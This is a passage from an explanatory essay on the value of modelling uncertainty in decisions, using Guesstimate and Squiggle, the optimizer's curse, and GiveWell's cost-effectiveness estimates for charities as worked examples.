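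In the same example, the EVIU would be zero for a distribution of any width, because the mean is always the best decision under squared error. With other losses, a distribution that is too narrow affects both the calculated EVIU and the analyst's actual gain. Suppose the true standard deviation is twice what the analyst believes, both for the newsvendor with a shortage cost of 9 and a surplus cost of 1 and for the town building a sea wall.

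| Example | Gain the analyst calculates | Average gain from the analyst's decision | Gain from the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | 45 | 71 | 89 |
| Sea wall (million dollars) | 496 | 455 | 493 |

The newsvendor gains more than the analyst calculated, because planning on the mean was even worse than it seemed. The town gains less. Its wall has a 4% chance of failing, not the 0.03% the analyst estimated, and the expected loss is about 50 million dollars instead of 9 million. In both cases the narrow distribution is still far better than the point estimate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a point estimate as the limiting case of a distribution that is too narrow.

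But an analyst who assumes too narrow a distribution can also miss the whole benefit. Suppose a project pays $1-u^2$, where $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $-3$ and $3$, and turning it down pays nothing. The best guess for $u$ is zero, which makes the project look worth 1, but on average it loses 2, so the EVIU is 2. An analyst who believes that $u$ lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$ calculates an average payoff of 0.25, accepts the project and reports an EVIU of zero. With a range of $-2$ to $2$, the analyst would correctly turn the project down but calculate an EVIU of only 0.33.

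Hammitt and Shlyakhter use a problem of this form to show that overconfidence can also raise the calculated EVPI. With the range from $-2$ to $2$, the calculated EVPI is 0.33, but the true value is 0.22. Overconfidence here therefore leads analysts to overestimate the value of research and underestimate the value of including uncertainty. Hammitt and Shlyakhter expect overconfidence to lower the calculated EVPI in most risk analyses, where the payoffs are roughly proportional to the uncertain quantities.

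### Which decisions get studied

An average of published results would probably overstate the gain in an ordinary decision, because the published cases are not a random sample. Building a stochastic model takes effort, so researchers mostly build one where they expect uncertainty to matter, and reporting the VSS is a natural way to show that the effort was worthwhile. They rarely build one where the best guess is obviously good enough, so the many zeros those decisions would produce are mostly missing from the literature.

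Researchers do sometimes publish a VSS of zero, as Cavellucci and Usberti did. They recommend scenarios in which demand shifts between parts of the network, since those could change the best layout. This is sensible, because real demand does shift that way. It also means that researchers who get a near-zero VSS may try other scenarios until the VSS is larger, but they have less reason to recheck a large one.

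## Does it justify using Guesstimate or Squiggle instead of single numbers?

Sometimes it does. An analyst who multiplies medians in a model with very uncertain inputs can gain a lot by switching to distributions, but one who already uses well-chosen means will often make the same decision either way.

### The tools

Guesstimate, which Ozzie Gooen launched in 2015, is an online spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a range instead of a number. The user types the two ends of a 90% range, and Guesstimate runs a Monte Carlo simulation with about 5,000 samples. Early on, Gooen used it, among other things, to decide when to leave for meetings, a problem much like Henrion's trip to the airport. The tutorial *Guesstimate* recommends the program for rough estimates but warns that large models with many connections become hard to read.

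In 2019 Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which developed Squiggle, a small programming language for the same work. In Squiggle, "0.1 to 10" stands for a distribution, which the user can add or multiply like a number. QURI's Squiggle AI uses a language model to draft Squiggle programs from a question in plain English.

Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, the website that hosts Squiggle models, still work, but QURI has stopped developing them. Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would have no full-time employees. It has enough money to cover basic upkeep for at least four years.

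The makers of these tools do not seem to use the term EVIU, but they make a similar argument. In *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact*, Nuño Sempere, a former QURI researcher, urges the charity evaluator GiveWell to use distributions, mainly because doing so may change the bottom line.

### Three uncertain factors

Suppose a project's benefit is the product of three independent factors. Each has a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 0.1 to 10, so each factor and the product have a median of 1. But the product's mean is about 18.9, because occasional very high values pull it up. If the project costs 5, an analyst who multiplies the medians turns it down, and one who uses the whole distribution accepts it. The EVIU is 18.9 minus 5, or 13.9.

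An analyst who multiplied the three means would also accept the project. Each mean is about 2.66, and since the factors are independent, multiplying the means also gives 18.9. Against that baseline the EVIU is zero. Guesstimate is still useful here for turning a range into a mean, since few people would guess that a range of 0.1 to 10 has a mean of 2.66. But one formula does the same job. For a lognormal quantity with median $m$ and a 90% range from $a$ to $b$,

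$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln(b/a)}{3.29}$$

The mean of 18.9 is also sensitive to extreme values. About 70% of it comes from the 3% of cases in which the product is above 100. If no factor could fall outside its range of 0.1 to 10, the mean would be only about 5.5 and the EVIU about 0.5. The user would type the same three ranges either way, so nearly all the calculated gain comes from extreme values that the user may never have thought about. Guesstimate's estimate of the mean would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 5 from 5,000 samples.

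Sempere's example of a changed bottom line is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations when best guesses imply many should exist. An analysis with distributions gives a good chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. The three factors can show how this happens. If their product were the expected number of other civilisations in the galaxy, its mean would be 18.9, but it would have an even chance of being below 1. Someone who wants to know how likely an outcome is therefore needs the distribution, although a donor who wants to do the most good on average needs only the mean.

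### The optimizer's curse

GiveWell directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to programmes it considers highly cost-effective. It estimates how much good each programme does per dollar, as a multiple of a benchmark based on giving cash to poor people, and generally funds programmes above a certain bar. Noah Haber, who shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, argued that choosing programmes by best guesses favours the ones with the most uncertain evidence.

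This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest noisy estimate tends to be overestimated. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) credits a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler with formally recognizing it. Suppose ten programmes are all worth exactly 5, and each estimate is right on average but has an error with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 9.6. A donor who believes it will be disappointed but won't have chosen badly, because the programmes are equally good. The choice suffers when some estimates are noisier than others, because a noisier estimate is more likely to be the highest by luck.

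The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the donor would expect of such a programme before seeing the evidence. If the prior is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $y$ has a normal error with standard deviation $s$, the corrected estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu)$$

The larger an estimate's standard error, the closer the adjusted estimate is to the prior mean. With a prior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, an estimate of 12 with a standard error of 6 shrinks to 6.4, and an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 9.5. The ranking reverses, and a donor who chose by the original estimates would get 3.1 less on average than one who chose by the adjusted estimates.

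This correction comes from the prior, and adding ranges alone would not produce it. If the donor entered 12 and 10 in Guesstimate with their error ranges but no prior, the means would still be 12 and 10, and the ranking would not change. Once the donor has shrunk the estimates to 6.4 and 9.5, those two numbers are enough to make the right choice. Shrinking them requires some idea of how noisy each estimate is, but not a simulation.

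### GiveWell's charities in Squiggle

Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao entered the same contest with Squiggle versions of GiveWell's models for five charities. They replaced GiveWell's inputs with distributions that had the same means, so any change in the results came from the shape of the formulas, such as dividing by an uncertain quantity. The table gives the benefit per 1,000 dollars, in units equivalent to doubling one person's consumption for a year.

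| Charity | GiveWell's estimate | Mean from Squiggle | 95% range | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller International | 54.1 | 61.1 | 46.5–81.9 | +13% |
| New Incentives | 45.8 | 52.1 | 13.9–117 | +14% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 37.5 | 38.4 | 23.4–61.6 | +2% |
| Malaria Consortium | 31.0 | 31.8 | 19.6–45.2 | +3% |
| GiveDirectly | 3.35 | 3.59 | 1.67–6.82 | +7% |

The order of the charities did not change, so the EVIU is zero for a donor who gives everything to the best one. Tanae Rao later acknowledged in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* that the changes in the means were "so slight" that they might not justify the work.

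A small correction can still change whether a programme gets funded, but the gain tends to be small because the options were already close in value. For example, an increase of 14% would raise a programme from 5.5 times the benchmark to about 6.3 times, above GiveWell's current bar of 6. If the money would otherwise go to something worth 6 times the benchmark, funding this programme instead gains only about 4%.

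Rao thought that correcting for the optimizer's curse was a better reason to model uncertainty. Under a normal prior with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, in the table's units, New Incentives fell from second place to fourth. But all four leading charities have means more than four standard deviations above the prior's mean, which suggests that the prior is too narrow. GiveWell had also already discounted weak evidence in its inputs, so the correction partly counts the same doubts twice. Rao called the approach rough, and in a later note no longer endorsed all the arguments in the post.

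### GiveWell's reply

In December 2023 GiveWell replied to its critics in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, written by Adam Salisbury. GiveWell argued that it already did most of the necessary shrinking, one input at a time. For example, a trial had found that treating children for worms raised their income as adults by about 10%. GiveWell counted only 13% of this effect, because it thought the result was implausibly large and nobody had replicated it. It took the evidence for drugs that prevent seasonal malaria almost at face value, because several good trials agreed.

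Haber had suggested judging programmes by a low percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness, such as the 20th. In the example with estimates of 12 and 10, the 20th percentiles are about 7.0 and 9.2, which ranks the programmes correctly. GiveWell objected that applying the rule to estimates it had already adjusted would penalise uncertainty twice. Suppose one programme has an estimate of 25 with an error of 6, and another has an estimate of 8.3 with an error of 1. With the same prior, these estimates shrink to 9 and 8, so the first programme is better on average. But the 20th percentiles of the shrunken distributions are about 6.7 and 7.2, so a donor who applied Haber's rule to them would choose the second.

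GiveWell's defence depends on how well it adjusts its inputs, and it found cases where it had not adjusted them enough. To allow for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, it had reduced the estimated benefit of mosquito nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The tests behind these figures were so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. GiveWell's figures also implied that the rotavirus vaccine could address only 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, against 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. GiveWell admits it cannot prove its adjustments are right, because it rarely learns the true values.

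One reader of Salisbury's post argued that the optimizer's curse might hardly affect GiveWell's rankings. If a few programmes are truly far better than the rest and the errors are modest, noise will seldom lift a poor programme above them. This is plausible, but GiveWell's models multiply many uncertain inputs, so the errors multiply too and may be as extreme as the real differences. The reader suggested that GiveWell measure the errors.

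### GiveWell's current practice

GiveWell now publishes ranges for many inputs but still decides largely by best guesses. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (December 2025) explains a $96 million grant for mosquito nets. For its Nigerian example, it gives the 25th to 75th percentile range for each uncertain input and shows how each range affects the result, but the overall estimate of 15 times the value of cash is a single number. GiveWell also moved its noisy regional estimates of malaria deaths towards the national average, an informal version of shrinkage.

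GiveWell has also begun to compare old predictions with results. According to its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have children vaccinated, averted about 8,000 deaths instead of the predicted 4,000. The main reason was that the programme cost about half as much per child as expected. A programme that installed chlorine dispensers did worse than predicted, because only about a third as many people as expected were treating their water.

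These errors are much larger than the 2–14% changes from running GiveWell's models with distributions. GiveWell could have seen from wide ranges that such errors were possible, but it needed new data to learn their direction. New Incentives was close to the funding bar when GiveWell first considered it. Turning it down would have been a mistake that more modelling of the same evidence might not have prevented.

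### What the modelling costs

The net gain from modelling uncertainty is the EVIU minus the cost of the work. Nolan and colleagues spent about 300 hours on their contest entry, not counting the development of Squiggle. At 50 dollars an hour, that would be 15,000 dollars, and improving the mosquito net grant by less than 0.02% would cover it. Expense is therefore a weak argument against modelling uncertainty for an organisation of GiveWell's size. A stronger argument is that its researchers might gain more by checking their best guesses. GiveWell also prefers spreadsheets to code because more of its staff and readers can follow them.

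Guesstimate may not be worth using for small decisions. Its tutorial suggests using it to choose a microwave, but even an hour's work could easily be worth more than the money it saves.

Language models make it faster to build models with uncertainty. Gooen found that Squiggle AI cut his time per model from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes, and a run cost less than 40 cents. But its drafts often left out important considerations and were overconfident, and ranges that are too narrow can hide the whole benefit of including uncertainty. As language models improve, users may also need a special tool less, because they can ask a general-purpose language model to write the simulation. Gooen cited the growing power of language models as one reason he doubted that Squiggle could support a large company.

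### Ranges inside a wrong model

GiveWell pointed out that a simulation covers only the uncertainty in the model's inputs. If the model leaves out an important benefit, both the best guess and the distribution will be wrong.

GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, is a good test case. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes an earlier Squiggle model of this one charity, which took Sam Nolan about 40 hours. The later joint version in the table gave a 95% range of 1.67 to 6.82. After new research, GiveWell (2026) estimates that GiveDirectly's main programme is three to four times as cost-effective as GiveWell previously thought. That is roughly 10 to 13 in the same units, well above the range.

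The old model probably undercounted or omitted some benefits, such as lower mortality and gains to the wider community. Nolan and colleagues had deliberately kept GiveWell's structure, so their ranges could not allow for this. The new estimate is still below the funding bar and far below those for the other four charities in the table, so even an error of this size would not have changed which charity ranked first.

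### Benefits that EVIU leaves out

Henrion's case for modelling uncertainty goes beyond EVIU. RISK-ACADEMY's *The wisdom of knowing how little you know* lists seven reasons from his 2020 talk. EVIU directly captures two of them, lopsided losses and risk aversion. Two more, combining several sources of information and re-examining the best estimate, contribute to EVIU only if they change the decision. The other three are deciding whether to pay for more information, finding which parts of a model to refine, and meeting an ethical responsibility to be clear about the limits of one's knowledge.

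Nolan and colleagues considered the value of information more important than any change in the averages. They calculated that perfect information about the five charities would be worth up to 11.3% of GiveWell's budget, even though the EVIU was zero. For New Incentives alone, the figure was 10.3%. Since real research never removes all uncertainty, they suggested spending about a tenth of the total. They assumed that all the money goes to the best charity and did not correct for the optimizer's curse.

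An analyst can sometimes find out what to research without a simulation. In GiveWell's Nigerian example, the funding bar was 8 times the value of cash. Changing the malaria death rate from its 25th to its 75th percentile moved the result from 7 to 22 times, while no other input on its own brought it below the bar, so the death rate is an obvious thing to investigate. But the analyst does need a simulation to estimate how often several moderately bad values would together bring the programme below the bar, because varying one input at a time does not show this.

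Modelling uncertainty can also help a funder decide when to re-evaluate a programme. *The Funder's Meta-Problem* (Naguib, 2023) simulated a funder who chooses programmes repeatedly. Policies that used probabilities to time re-evaluations did substantially better than naive ones, such as relying on a single study. An EVIU calculated for this year's grants alone would not include that gain, because it comes from better decisions in later years.
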